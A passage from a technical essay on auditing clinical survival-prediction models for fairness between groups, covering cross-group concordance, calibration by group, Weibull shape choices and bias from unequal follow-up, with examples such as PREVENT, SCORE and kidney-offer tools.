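The third test concerned the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed to predict cardiovascular disease. The equations have separate versions for men and women and don't use race. Among about 20,000 patients in a US database of health records, within-group concordance was higher for women (0.825) than for men (0.745), so by that measure the equations serve women better. But cross-group concordance was 0.815 when a man had the earlier event and 0.755 when a woman did. A clinic that used the equations to decide who gets preventive care first would therefore wrongly rank women behind men more often than the reverse. Wang and colleagues consider this difference small compared with the one for stroke.

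Cross-group concordance becomes unwieldy with many groups, because four groups already produce 16 figures. In August 2026, Wang, Hong and colleagues, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, proposed a group-level index with one figure per group. It covers every comparable pair with at least one member in the group:

P(Ri > Rj | Ti < Tj, Gi = A or Gj = A)

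Zhang and Weiss's algorithm uses the same pairs but counts those within the group twice. With only two groups, every cross-group pair enters both groups' figures, so the simpler index no longer shows which group the model favours. It is more informative with three or more groups.

In a test set of 166,088 patients, the PREVENT equation for heart attacks, strokes and related disease had a within-group concordance of 0.683 for people with public insurance and 0.787 for those with private insurance, a difference of 0.104. The group-level figures were 0.630 and 0.816, a difference of 0.186. Within-group concordance was about 0.77 for Black, White and Asian patients. Group-level concordance was also about 0.77 for Black and White patients, but it was 0.840 for Asian patients.

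An auditor could reach opposite conclusions about the same equation and the same patients depending on whether the analysis accounts for the timing of the outcome. When Wang and colleagues, in the same paper, treated the outcome as yes or no and ignored its timing, the group-level figure was 0.710 for Asian patients and 0.79 for Black and White patients, which reversed the ranking of the groups. The ranking also reversed for Hispanic or Latino patients, whose figure was higher than the comparison group's when timing counted (0.841 against 0.775) but lower when it didn't (0.710 against 0.785). The paper doesn't explain these reversals. One possible cause is that follow-up averaged 7.1 years for a ten-year prediction, and a yes/no analysis may count patients who left early as free of disease.

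### Sufficiency as calibration in each group

For survival times, sufficiency means that patients with the same prediction have the same chance of remaining event-free in every group:

P(T > t | R, G) = P(T > t | R) for every t

Calibration in each group is a slightly stronger requirement than sufficiency. If, in every group, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event, then the prediction means the same thing for everyone and sufficiency holds. Sufficiency would also hold if 30% of them had the event in every group, but the tool would then underestimate their risk by the same amount in each group.

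At a single horizon, the auditor sorts each group's patients into bands by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each band with the observed frequency of events. Censoring makes the observed frequency uncertain, so auditors estimate it with the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each censored patient as at risk until the moment they leave observation. Zhang and Weiss use ten bands per group and combine the differences into a Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic:

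HL = Σ n(KM - p)² / (p(1-p))

Here n is the number of patients in a band, KM is the Kaplan-Meier estimate and p is the average prediction. Under this definition, a model is fairly calibrated if no group's statistic is significant at the 5% level, or if the groups have similar errors.

This test is less likely to detect miscalibration in small groups. Suppose a tool predicts 20% in a band where 25% have the event. The error adds about 0.3 to the expected test statistic if the band holds 20 patients, and about 16 if it holds 1,000. If all ten bands had an error of this size, a group of 10,000 patients would fail the test, while a group of 200 would usually pass. A minority group's predictions could therefore be as poorly calibrated as the majority's, or worse, and still count as fair.

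Do and colleagues instead average the absolute difference between predicted and observed risk across the bands, and compare the averages between groups. This measure has the opposite problem, because it makes even a perfectly calibrated tool look worse for the smaller group. With 20 patients in a band and a true risk of 20%, chance alone produces an average difference of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point when there are 1,000 patients. Absolute differences also hide the direction of errors. If the tool overestimates one group's risk by 5 points and underestimates the other's by 5, the measured disparity is zero, even though these errors could lead surgeons to opposite mistakes.

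They also compare Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on how common the event is. If a tool correctly gives everyone in one group a 50% risk and everyone in another a 10% risk, the scores are 0.25 and 0.09, even though the tool has no calibration error in either group.

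Calibration at one horizon is weak evidence of calibration at others. In the earlier example, two Weibull groups have the same median wait of 12 months but different shapes. Suppose a tool predicts group A's curve for everyone. At 12 months, it is perfectly calibrated in both groups. But for group B, it predicts almost four times the true chance of an offer within 3 months, and too low a chance within 24 months.

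One way to cover the whole curve is to plot each group's Kaplan-Meier curve against its average predicted curve. *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) turns this comparison into a calibration score for each group and resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between groups. Do and colleagues drew such a plot for the Minnesota data, using a neural-network version of the Cox model without sex as an input. The predicted curve for men matched the observed one, but women's predicted survival was too low. On the same data, Wang and colleagues had almost equalised cross-group concordance by leaving out sex. The comparison is loose because the two teams fitted different models, but it suggests that leaving out sex can improve fairness by one criterion and worsen it by another.

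Average curves can match even when predictions for particular patients are wrong. In the master's thesis *Multicalibration in Survival Analysis* (LMU Munich), Becker (2021) sets a stricter standard. The average difference between the predicted probability of the event and what happened must be no larger than a tolerance α for every combination of subgroup, predicted value and time point. No dataset is big enough to check every combination, so she divides predictions and times into intervals.

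Her simplest version uses one interval for all times, so early and late errors can cancel. The tool that predicts group A's curve for group B overstates the chance of an offer by 14 points at month 5 and understates it by 18 points at month 21, but its average error over the first 21 or 22 months is zero. The errors cancel at the same horizon where the two groups' restricted means are equal, because the area between the two curves is the difference between the restricted means. Groups with different Weibull shapes need at least one check early in the curve and one late.

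### A test with planted bias

Sonabend and colleagues tested which measures change when a model is deliberately made worse for one group. In 29 survival datasets, they damaged the data for a disadvantaged group either by shuffling the characteristics of a growing share of its patients, up to 90%, or by removing a growing share of its patients. Each time they fitted a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, and calculated the difference between the two groups on eight measures.

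The difference in within-group concordance grew steadily with the damage. Shuffling 90% of the group's records widened it by about 0.12, according to the fitted line. Both tested versions of the concordance index detected both kinds of damage, as did two scoring rules, one of them a Brier score averaged over time. Two other scoring rules, both based on likelihood, responded clearly only when patients were missing.

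Of the two calibration measures, van Houwelingen's alpha detected both kinds of damage, but D-calibration did not reliably detect either. Alpha compares the predicted and observed numbers of events. D-calibration takes each patient's predicted survival probability at the time of their actual event and checks whether these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the predictions are right.

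A likely explanation is that a model can remain D-calibrated after losing all information that distinguishes a group's members. If it gives everyone the group's true average survival curve, the values that D-calibration checks are still spread evenly. Shuffling destroys the information that within-group concordance measures, so the experiment favoured concordance. If Sonabend and colleagues had instead doubled every predicted hazard in the disadvantaged group, the ranking within the group would not have changed, so within-group concordance would have missed the bias. Calibration measures should have detected it. The experiment supports within-group concordance as a check for uninformative predictions, but not as a general check for bias.

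### The criteria in a minimal Weibull case

A simple example shows how much the criteria can disagree. Groups A and B are the same size and have Weibull event times with the same shape k, but A's hazard is always twice B's. The model's only input is the patient's group, and it predicts that group's true survival curve for each patient.

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups at every horizon, so it satisfies sufficiency. It fails independence because group A's hazard is twice group B's, which makes A's survival function the square of B's. When 50% of group B are still event-free, only 25% of group A are. This 25-point difference is the largest at any time, whatever the values of k and λ.

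For separation, we compare pairs with one patient from each group. While both are event-free, the group A patient's hazard is twice the group B patient's, so the group A patient has the earlier event in 2/(2+1), or two thirds, of pairs. The model always gives the group A patient the higher risk, so it ranks a pair correctly exactly when that patient has the earlier event. The table counts tied predictions as half right, as Zhang and Weiss do.

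| Measure | Group A (hazard twice as high) | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error at any time | 0 | 0 |
| Within-group concordance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cross-group concordance, this group first | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled concordance | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Group-level concordance | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Calibration, within-group concordance and group-level concordance are the same for both groups, but cross-group concordance differs by the largest amount possible. Giving everyone the same prediction would make the two cross-group figures equal at 0.5 and satisfy independence, but the predictions would be wrong for at least one group. Using the average of the two curves, for example, would be up to 12.5 points too optimistic for group A and up to 12.5 points too pessimistic for group B.

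The difference shrinks when the model has more information about each patient. Suppose each patient also has a known characteristic that multiplies the hazard, and the logarithm of this multiplier is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A patient one standard deviation above the average then has 2.7 times the typical hazard. If the model uses each patient's true hazard, the cross-group figures are 0.85 when A comes first and 0.57 when B does. With a standard deviation of 2, they are 0.87 and 0.78. None of these numbers depends on k, because the hazard ratio between two patients with the same shape parameter is constant over time.

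With a standard deviation of 1, within-group concordance is 0.73 in both groups. All four figures are then close to those for Black and White participants in the Cox model for stroke (0.72 and 0.75 within groups, 0.83 and 0.62 across them), so a model that predicted every patient's risk correctly could produce a cross-group difference of that size. Wang and colleagues report no calibration results for the stroke models, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models overestimate Black participants' risk or just lack good predictors.

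The same reasoning may explain why the Minnesota difference was so large. Within-group concordance was only 0.60 and 0.67, so sex provided much of that Cox model's predictive information. Do and colleagues' neural-network model had an overall concordance of 0.80 on the same data.

### Queues, thresholds and advice

The case for cross-group concordance is strongest when patients queue for a scarce resource, because a patient's place depends on how the model ranks them against everyone else. Wang and colleagues make this argument for waiting lists and referral queues. A patient wrongly ranked below a member of another group may lose a treatment to that person, and neither within-group concordance nor a single group-level figure would show which group's patients tend to lose out.

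However, requiring equal cross-group concordance can make a ranking less accurate. In the minimal Weibull case, always putting the group A patient first orders two thirds of cross-group pairs correctly, while a coin toss orders only half correctly. The coin toss gives both groups equal concordance, but more patients have the event while someone at lower risk is treated ahead of them.

An auditor of a queue should calculate cross-group concordance in both directions, then check calibration before recommending a change. If the model is calibrated in both groups, as in the minimal case, a difference between the two values comes from missing information, and the best remedy is to find better predictors. If the model underestimates one group's risk, as in Do and colleagues' first example, correcting that group's predictions improves the ranking and reduces the difference.

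Survival models used in transplantation may well be missing information. *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (2026) found that survival models correctly order two kidney recipients roughly 60% of the time. This is close to the minimal case, where a model that uses only group membership has an overall concordance of 0.58. The UK liver scheme poses another difficulty because it ranks patients by the benefit of a transplant, and nobody can observe the same patient's survival both with and without one. Concordance can therefore test the two survival predictions separately, but not the benefit score used for ranking.

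Suppose instead that a hospital offers extra monitoring to every candidate whose risk of dying within three years exceeds 20%, and has enough staff for all of them. Concordance then matters much less, because one patient's monitoring doesn't depend on another's rank. For threshold decisions like this, Wang and colleagues suggest looking at calibration, error rates at the threshold and clinical usefulness. Calibration near 20% at the three-year horizon should come first, because it ensures that the cutoff represents the same risk in every group.

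Calibration isn't sufficient on its own. If group B's three-year risk were 15% in the minimal case, group A's would be 28%. The hospital would monitor everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so it would miss every death in group B even though the model was perfectly calibrated. The auditor should also report the share of deaths missed in each group, to check separation at a fixed horizon. Lowering the cutoff only for group B would even out these shares, but the hospital would then treat patients with the same predicted risk differently. Lowering the cutoff for everyone avoids this problem, if the budget allows.

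Calibration is the most important criterion for advice about one patient. Becker makes the same point about predictions that inform a decision without determining it. A surgeon using the kidney offer tool weighs the predicted number of months until transplant against the kidney on offer. If the tool doubled every candidate's predicted wait, all the concordance indices would stay the same, but surgeons might accept poor kidneys because they expected a long wait.

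An auditor can test the two times the tool displays by checking whether, in each age group, about 50% of candidates had another offer by the first time and 90% by the second, using Kaplan-Meier estimates to account for those still waiting. Passing at both times wouldn't guarantee calibration at others. For example, the log-logistic and Weibull curves compared earlier agree on both percentages but not on the chance of an early offer. For surgeons whose patients can wait only a few months, the auditor should also check calibration at an earlier time.

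Predictions also have to distinguish between patients in the same group. A tool that gave every older candidate the average curve for older candidates could pass all these calibration tests without helping the surgeon distinguish one older candidate from another. Its concordance within that group would be 0.5, so within-group concordance is the natural second check.

Independence does not suit any of these decisions when the groups' real risks or waits differ. Giving the groups equal predictions would misinform the surgeon, and in a queue or at a threshold it would hide which patients are in more danger. Independence is a more reasonable standard for the waits themselves, because they depend partly on allocation rules that people can change.

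## Fitting Weibull models to each group: one shape or several

Auditors often compare whole curves between groups by fitting a Weibull model to the observed event times. The fitted curves are smooth, account for censored patients, and continue past the end of the data. But the auditor has to decide whether all groups share one shape k, and this choice can create or hide a difference between groups.

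Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. A patient whose event happened at time t contributes h(t)·S(t) to that probability, and a patient censored at time t contributes S(t).

### Three designs

Let x stand for a patient's characteristics, b for their weights and a for a constant. There are three common ways to include the group:

- Shared shape: everyone has the same k, and λ = exp(a_group + b·x), so the group changes only the scale.
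- Group-specific shape: k also depends on the group, but the weights b are the same for everyone.
- Separate models: each group has its own k, a and b.

With two groups and seven other characteristics, as in the kidney tool's waiting-time model, a model with one shared shape has 10 parameters, a model with group-specific shapes has 11, and separate models have 18 in total. If group is the only characteristic in the model, group-specific shapes and separate models are equivalent.

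As shown earlier, a shared shape makes the hazard ratio constant:

h_A(t) / h_B(t) = (λ_B/λ_A)^k

S_A(t) therefore equals S_B(t) raised to the power of the hazard ratio. If that ratio is above 1, group A's survival function is lower than group B's at every time after zero, so the curves never cross.

The fitted model will have this pattern even if the data contradict it. Groups A and B from earlier share a median wait of 12 months but have shapes of 1 and 2. Suppose an auditor has complete data on many patients, half from each group, and fits one shape to all of them. The best fit is k = 1.29, with medians of 14.7 months for A and 10.0 months for B, even though the true medians are equal. The fitted chances of an offer within 3 months are 8.5% for A and 13.6% for B. The true chances are 15.9% and 4.2%, so the model identifies the wrong group as worse off.

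### When the shapes differ

Solving the earlier crossing equation, (t/λ_A)^k_A = (t/λ_B)^k_B, for t gives the crossing time:

t* = (λ_A^k_A / λ_B^k_B)^(1/(k_A - k_B))

Suppose the event is death, with k = 0.8 and λ = 60 months in group A, and k = 1.2 and λ = 40 months in group B. The survival curves cross at 17.8 months, when 69% of each group are alive. Before then, a larger share of group A has died, and afterwards a larger share of group B has.

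The hazard ratio is now (k_A/k_B)(t/t*)^(k_A - k_B), which changes with time. Group A's hazard is 2.1 times group B's at month 1, equal to it at month 6.5 and 0.41 times as high at month 60. The hazards always cross before the survival functions do. Between months 6.5 and 17.8, the surviving members of group A are at lower risk of dying than those of group B, even though a larger share of group A has died.

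A single hazard ratio for these groups would be an average that depends on how long the study lasted. A Cox model would estimate roughly 1.2 from one year of follow-up and roughly 0.7 from five years, so two auditors with good data but different follow-up periods could disagree about which group is at higher risk.

The crossing time is very hard to estimate when the shapes are close. With scales of 40 and 50 months and shapes of 1.0 and 1.1, the curves cross after 39 years, too late to matter to a clinic. If the second shape is 1.2 instead, they cross after less than 13 years. An auditor who reports a crossing time should also report its uncertainty.

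Comparing scale parameters doesn't help either. The scale λ is the time by which 63% of a group have had the event, so comparing scales compares the groups only at that percentile. If two groups have the same λ but different k, their survival curves cross at λ and differ everywhere else.

Some software uses the form S(t) = exp(-r·t^k), where r is a rate, and calls r the scale. The units of r depend on k, so comparing r between groups with different shapes is even less meaningful. For the two groups with a 12-month median, r is 0.058 and 0.0048 if time is in months, but 0.69 in both groups if time is in years. Survival probabilities at stated times, percentiles and restricted means don't have this problem.

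### Checking the shapes against the data

The usual first check is a plot of ln(-ln S(t)) against ln t for each group, with the Kaplan-Meier estimate as S(t). A Weibull distribution gives a straight line with slope k. The vertical gap between two groups' lines is the log of their hazard ratio, and the horizontal gap is the log of their time ratio.

| Pattern in the plot | Model it supports | What the auditor can report |
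|---|---|---|
| Straight and parallel | Weibull with a shared k | One hazard ratio and one time ratio |
| Straight, not parallel | Weibull with group-specific k | Risks at stated times, and the crossing time |
| Curved, constant vertical gap | Cox | One hazard ratio |
| Curved, constant horizontal gap | Accelerated failure time model from another family, such as the log-logistic | One time ratio |
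| Curved, neither gap constant | Flexible curves for each group | Risks at stated times within the follow-up period |

*NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14* (Latimer, 2011) recommends starting with this plot. The document advises companies and academics who submit survival analyses to NICE, which appraises treatments for the health service in England. In its example, which compares two arms of a trial, the lines bend after about five weeks. The bend might mean that no single Weibull curve fits, but it may also partly reflect the timetable of appointments, because the trial checked patients only every six weeks. In a fairness audit, groups that attend appointments at different intervals could appear to have different shapes for the same reason.

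A group's line can also bend because the group mixes different kinds of patients, such as the easy-to-match and hard-to-match candidates described earlier. The auditor should therefore repeat the check after accounting for patients' characteristics. One way is to calculate each patient's modelled cumulative hazard H(t) at their recorded time. If the model is right, these values should behave in every group like censored times from a distribution with a constant hazard of 1. The starting point also matters, because waits that are Weibull when counted from joining the list generally aren't when counted from the start of dialysis.

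The auditor then tests whether the shapes are equal by fitting the shared-shape and group-specific models and doubling the difference between their log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probability each model gives to the data. With two groups, a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level and justifies separate shapes. If the result is smaller, the auditor can use a shared shape for convenience, but the test doesn't show that the shapes are equal.

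This distinction matters most for small groups. Suppose nobody is censored and the true shapes are 1 in a group with 1,000 events and 1.25 in a group with 20. The test will detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, even though, if both medians are 12 months, the chances of an offer within 3 months are 15.9% and 11.5%. With 10,000 events in each group, the test would detect a difference between shapes of 1 and 1.03 about three times in four, although with the same medians the chances of an offer within 3 months would differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

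Even if the Weibull lines look straight, another family may fit better. For example, the log hazard of a Gompertz distribution is linear in t, whereas that of a Weibull is linear in ln t. The generalised gamma distribution has a third parameter and includes the Weibull as a special case. Spline models join smooth pieces and can fit almost any hazard.

Analysts commonly compare families by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), 2m - 2L, where m is the number of parameters, L is the log-likelihood, and lower values are better. The likelihood ratio test is valid only when one model is a special case of the other, as the Weibull is of the generalised gamma. Latimer found that some submissions to NICE had wrongly used it to compare unrelated families. If the Weibull has the lowest AIC, it is the best of the candidates by that criterion, but they may all fit badly. AIC also doesn't measure how well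 a model fits times after the data end.

A distribution family may also fit one group but not another. Akbash and Matsak (2026), in *Statistical analysis of the remaining human life expectancy*, tested five families on deaths among people born in 1900. The Gompertz-Makeham distribution, which adds a constant to a Gompertz hazard, fitted Norwegian women aged 30 to 80, with a misfit statistic of 57 against a limit of 64. For Norwegian men, a group of almost the same size, the statistic was 156. Replacing the constant with a Weibull hazard gave an acceptable fit for both sexes. An auditor who had checked only the women, or only the two sexes combined, could have missed the poor fit for men.

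Akbash and Matsak's results for England and Wales show how sample size affects these tests. With more than 320,000 people of each sex, the tests rejected all five families. They then kept a random 10% of the women and 2% of the men, and most of the families passed. They argue that this thinning reduces the influence of wars and migration. But random thinning removes, on average, the same share of deaths at every age, so it leaves any distortion proportionally unchanged and makes the test less able to detect it. With large samples, it is more useful to ask how many percentage points the fitted curve is off, and whether an error of that size would change a decision.

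### Heart disease equations for men and women

Developers of heart disease equations have handled sex in several of these ways. The 1991 equations from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US study, used one Weibull accelerated failure time model for both men and women. *Independent external validation of cardiovascular disease mortality in women* lists sex as one of the inputs, alongside age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. The shape depended on the person's predicted risk, so sex could affect it only through that prediction.

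The SCORE charts, which European doctors used to estimate the ten-year risk of dying from cardiovascular disease, gave each sex its own shape. According to *Estimation of ten-year risk of fatal cardiovascular disease in Europe* (2003), the developers had data on 88,080 women and 117,098 men, of whom 7,934 died of cardiovascular disease. Made, Nonterah and colleagues (2021), in *Ten-year risk of fatal cardiovascular disease*, set out the baseline formula:

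S(age) = exp(-exp(α)·(age - 20)^p)

SCORE has one model for coronary deaths and another for other cardiovascular deaths. The ten-year risk from each is 1 - S(age + 10)/S(age). Men and women have different values of α and p, but cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking have the same effects in both, so SCORE is an example of the group-specific design. The exponent p is the shape k, although *Population Specific and Up to Date Cardiovascular Risk Charts*, which adapts SCORE to Switzerland, calls it the scale parameter.

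In the charts for low-risk countries, the coronary model's shape is 4.71 for men and 6.36 for women. For a man and a woman with the same cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking status, the man's modelled hazard of coronary death is about 12 times the woman's at age 40, 6 times at 50 and 3 times at 65. With a shared shape, the ratio would have been the same at all these ages. The survival functions would not cross until about age 126, so checking only for a crossing would have missed this large change in the hazard ratio.

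Later tools have mostly dropped the Weibull curve but kept the separation by sex. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Mortality in a Middle Eastern Country* describes Globorisk as a Cox model with a separate baseline hazard for each sex. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* reports that SCORE2, the successor to SCORE, has sex-specific models based on 677,684 people and 30,121 cardiovascular events. The PREVENT equations are also sex-specific and estimate risk at fixed horizons without a Weibull curve. The datasets behind these tools are large enough to support separate models, but most clinical audit datasets are not.

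Separate equations don't guarantee equal calibration in a new population. *SCORE2‐Older Persons (SCORE2‐OP)* tested the version of SCORE2 for older people on 4,626 people in France. The model overestimated ten-year cardiovascular risk by 32% in women and 17% in men.

### Calibration when hazard ratios can vary

If a constant hazard ratio is a poor assumption, relaxing it should improve calibration. Nagpal, Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this on several datasets in *Deep Cox Mixtures for Survival Regression* (2021). Their model sorts patients into hidden groups, each with its own baseline hazard, so the hazard ratio between two patients can change over time. They compared it with an ordinary Cox model, a neural-network Cox model and a Weibull model in which both the shape and the scale depend on patient characteristics.

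The table gives the average absolute difference between predicted and observed survival, in percentage points. The breast cancer figures are for 108 months after diagnosis, and the figures for seriously ill hospital patients are for 58 days.

| Model | Hazard ratios constant? | Breast cancer, all | Breast cancer, non-White | Hospital, all | Hospital, non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | Yes | 7.2 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
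| Neural-network Cox | Yes | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Weibull, varying shape | No | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| Deep Cox Mixtures | No | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

The ordinary Cox model did badly on breast cancer, but its assumption of a constant hazard ratio can't be the main reason, since the neural-network version makes the same assumption and did almost as well as Deep Cox Mixtures. A more likely cause is that the ordinary model treats patient characteristics linearly. Relaxing the constant-ratio assumption helped somewhat more at 25 months, cutting the error for non-White patients from 1.5 points to 1.1. Among the hospital patients, the Weibull model had the largest errors even though its shape k varied, because letting k vary doesn't help much if the curve belongs to the wrong family.

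Nagpal and colleagues say that the largest improvements were in minority groups. Compared with the ordinary Cox model, this is true in the hospital data, but in the breast cancer data the improvement was about 6 points both overall and for non-White patients. The higher errors for non-White patients are partly due to this measure overstating error in smaller groups. In the hospital data, chance alone would produce an average error of roughly 4 points for the about 1,900 non-White patients, compared with less than 2 points for the full dataset. Comparisons between models within one group are more reliable because the sample size is the same.

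Nagpal and colleagues also tested their model on the Minnesota data, where the ordinary Cox model had a calibration error of about 10 points, compared with 2 points for the Weibull model. I don't think this is evidence against constant hazard ratios.

The baseline Cox model ordered only 66% of pairs correctly on these data, while Do and colleagues' neural-network Cox model, which makes the same assumption, ordered 80% correctly. The baseline's low score is therefore more likely due to poor fitting than to that assumption.

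Removing race from Deep Cox Mixtures raised its 108-month error by 11% overall and by 21% for non-White breast cancer patients.

### Separate fits and small groups

The main argument for separate fits is that they assume less. Latimer says analysts with data on individual patients generally don't need to rely on proportional hazards. He recommends testing the assumption and fitting each group separately if it fails. He also recommends using the same family of distributions for every group unless there is strong evidence against it, because different families can have very different tails. If one group had a Weibull curve and another a log-logistic curve, a difference in long waits might come entirely from the choice of family.

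His advice concerns the arms of clinical trials, so it applies only partly to a fairness audit. Randomisation makes trial arms similar in age and illness, and they are often about the same size. Demographic groups can differ in age, illness and size. A separate curve for each group describes how its members fare, but it doesn't show whether two otherwise similar patients from different groups have different prospects.

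The main argument against separate fits is that small groups give unstable estimates, especially in the tails. With 30 events and no censoring, a group whose true shape k is 1 has a 95% interval for k of about 0.76 to 1.32. If its median wait is 12 months, the estimated share still waiting after five years could range from about 0.3% to 10%. With 1,000 events, the range narrows to 2.3% to 4.0%. An auditor who compared only the best estimates could easily mistake this uncertainty for unfairness.

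The Pooled Cohort Equations, which US doctors used before PREVENT, had separate models for Black and White men and women. Nagpal and colleagues cite research showing that the equations overestimated cardiovascular risk for about 11.8 million US adults, especially among Black adults. The developers had far fewer Black participants than White ones, which may partly explain this.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, show how to estimate this uncertainty before building a model. The analyst specifies the likely predictors, their effects and the pattern of censoring, then calculates how wide the interval around each patient's predicted risk would be for a given sample size. In their example, a model of breast cancer recurrence within five years needs at least 355 participants to estimate the overall risk well and limit overfitting.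 It needs about 920 to keep intervals no wider than 20 percentage points for women with a true risk of 30% or less.

Even with 920 participants, predictions would be less certain for premenopausal women, who made up 26% of the data. With a 20% risk cutoff for considering chemotherapy, the average probability of misclassifying a woman would be 5.9% before menopause and 3.0% after. Riley and colleagues consider this difference small, but their model pools the two groups. A separate model for premenopausal women would have only about 240 participants, fewer than the minimum for the pooled model, though it would need one fewer parameter.

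Their method assumes a constant hazard, which is a Weibull with k fixed at 1. They checked this assumption on 220 patients and found average interval widths of 28.6 points with the constant hazard and 29.1 with a Weibull model, so estimating one shape parameter shared by all patients reduced precision very little. The comparison doesn't cover fitting a separate shape for each group, where a small group's k would depend on its own few events.

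For small groups, the group-specific design is often a good compromise because all patients contribute to the estimated effects of age, diabetes and other characteristics. The auditor can also pull each group's shape towards the overall value, more strongly for groups with fewer events. Suppose the overall shape is 1 and the logarithms of the groups' true shapes typically vary by about 0.1. A group with 30 events and a fitted shape of 1.5 would get an adjusted shape of 1.14, while a group with 1,000 events and the same fitted shape would get 1.47.

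This adjustment reduces false alarms, but it makes a small group with a truly unusual shape look more like the others, so the auditor should also report the unadjusted estimate and its interval. Riley and colleagues suggest recruiting a larger share of people from minority groups when data on them are scarce. The developers would then have to recalibrate the model, because its data would no longer match the population it serves.

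## Unequal follow-up and competing events

Collecting more patients makes estimates for small groups more stable, but it doesn't remove the error from choosing the wrong family of distributions. This error distorts the fitted curves of two otherwise identical groups in the same way if they have the same pattern of follow-up, but if one group has shorter follow-up, the distortions differ and the auditor may report a disparity that doesn't exist.

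Follow-up often differs in practice. One group may have joined the waiting list more recently, changed hospitals more often or lost insurance coverage.

### What a wrong model estimates

When no member of a model family matches the true distribution, fitting the model still produces parameter estimates. As the number of patients grows, these estimates approach the parameter values of the member closest to the true distribution, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls these values the pseudo-true parameter and cites Huber (1967) and White (1982).

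Hjort (1991), in *On inference in parametric survival data models*, extended the theory to censored data. Let h(s) be the true hazard, h_θ(s) the hazard of a model with parameters θ, and y(s) the share of patients who are still under observation at time s and have not had the event. Maximum likelihood then approaches the θ that minimises this quantity over the observed period:

∫ y(s) · [h(s) ln(h(s)/h_θ(s)) - h(s) + h_θ(s)] ds

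The bracket is zero when the two hazards agree and positive otherwise. The weight y(s) makes errors count most when many patients are under observation and not at all after follow-up ends. Two groups with the same true hazard but different censoring have different weights, so their best-fitting parameters can differ.

If the family includes the true distribution, the minimum is zero at the true parameters, whatever the censoring. Unequal follow-up then makes one group's estimates less precise but doesn't change the values they converge to.

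### A constant rate fitted to a rising hazard

Suppose the waits in two groups follow the same Weibull distribution, with k = 2 and a median of 12 months. An auditor assumes a constant hazard and estimates it in the usual way, dividing the number of events by the total time patients were observed. The table shows the result in a large sample.

| Follow-up | Fitted rate per month | Predicted chance of the event within 12 months |
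|---|---|---|
| 6 months for everyone | 0.028 | 29% |
| 24 months for everyone | 0.075 | 59% |
| Patients join evenly over the 24 months before the data end | 0.056 | 49% |
| Truth | Rises with time | 50% |

Hjort shows that this estimate approaches an average of the true hazard, weighted by y(s). Here the true hazard rises from zero to 0.058 per month at month 6 and 0.23 at month 24, so longer follow-up brings higher hazards into the average. An auditor who compared a group followed for 6 months with one followed for 24 months would find a gap of 30 percentage points, even though both groups have the same true hazard.

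Testing for statistical significance doesn't guard against this error. With 500 patients in each group, the two fitted rates would differ by about ten standard errors, and with more patients the false difference would look even more certain. Robust standard errors remain valid when the model is wrong, but they only describe how precisely the data determine the closest constant rate and don't correct the error in that rate.

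The table's third row is almost right at 12 months, but only by coincidence. It also shows that giving two groups the same maximum follow-up isn't enough to prevent a gap in predicted risk. If one group joined gradually and the other all at once, their predicted risks would differ by 10 points even if both had 24 months between the first registration and the end of the data.

### A Weibull curve fitted to log-logistic waits

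Letting k vary would solve that problem because the true distribution was a Weibull, but it doesn't help if the waits come from another family. Suppose both groups have log-logistic waits with S(t) = 1/(1+(t/12)^2), so the median is again 12 months. To see the effect of follow-up, we can choose a Weibull curve for each group that matches the true curve at two times, both early for one group and both late for the other.

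| | Matched at 3 and 6 months | Matched at 12 and 48 months | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape k | 1.88 | 1.02 | Not a Weibull |
| Offer within 3 months | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| Still waiting at 24 months | 5% | 25% | 20% |

The auditor would conclude that the hazard of an offer rises steeply in the first group and is nearly constant in the second. The two fitted curves cross at about 10 months, although the true curves are identical.

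Maximum likelihood uses every recorded time instead of matching at two points. If everyone is followed for 6 months, a maximum likelihood fit gives k = 1.90 and predicts that 5% will still be waiting at 24 months. With 48 months of follow-up, it gives k = 1.26 and predicts 23%. The shapes differ less than in the table, but the predicted shares at 24 months are still 18 percentage points apart.

Goodness-of-fit checks are unlikely to reveal the problem in the group with short follow-up. During the six months of data, the group's fitted curve stays within about 0.2 percentage points of the true curve. The large errors come after six months, when the group has no data.

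### Shortening men's follow-up on purpose

Do and colleagues tested the effect of unequal follow-up on real data. In the Minnesota dataset, where men and women had up to 15 years of follow-up, they reduced the men's maximum in steps to 7 years. In data from the Framingham Heart Study, they reduced it from 35 years to 15. They censored any man with a longer record at the new limit. They changed only the data used to train and tune the models.

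The gap in Brier scores between the sexes grew in both datasets. Calibration got worse while concordance changed relatively little, so an auditor who checked only concordance could have missed most of the deterioration.

These models were neural networks, not Weibull models, so using a flexible model doesn't remove the problem. Do and colleagues suggest that unequal follow-up distorts both the baseline survival function and the estimated hazard ratios. In the Minnesota data with the most heavily shortened follow-up, only women remained under observation after year 7. A model with one baseline hazard for both sexes would have to estimate later risk entirely from women and apply it to men.

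The experiment stopped men's follow-up at a fixed time regardless of their health. It didn't test what happens when sicker patients leave earlier, which the paper lists as future work.

### Transplant, death and removal from the list

Patients can leave a transplant waiting list by receiving an organ, dying or being removed, often because they have become too sick. These are all important outcomes, and they are competing events because each prevents the others from happening on the list.

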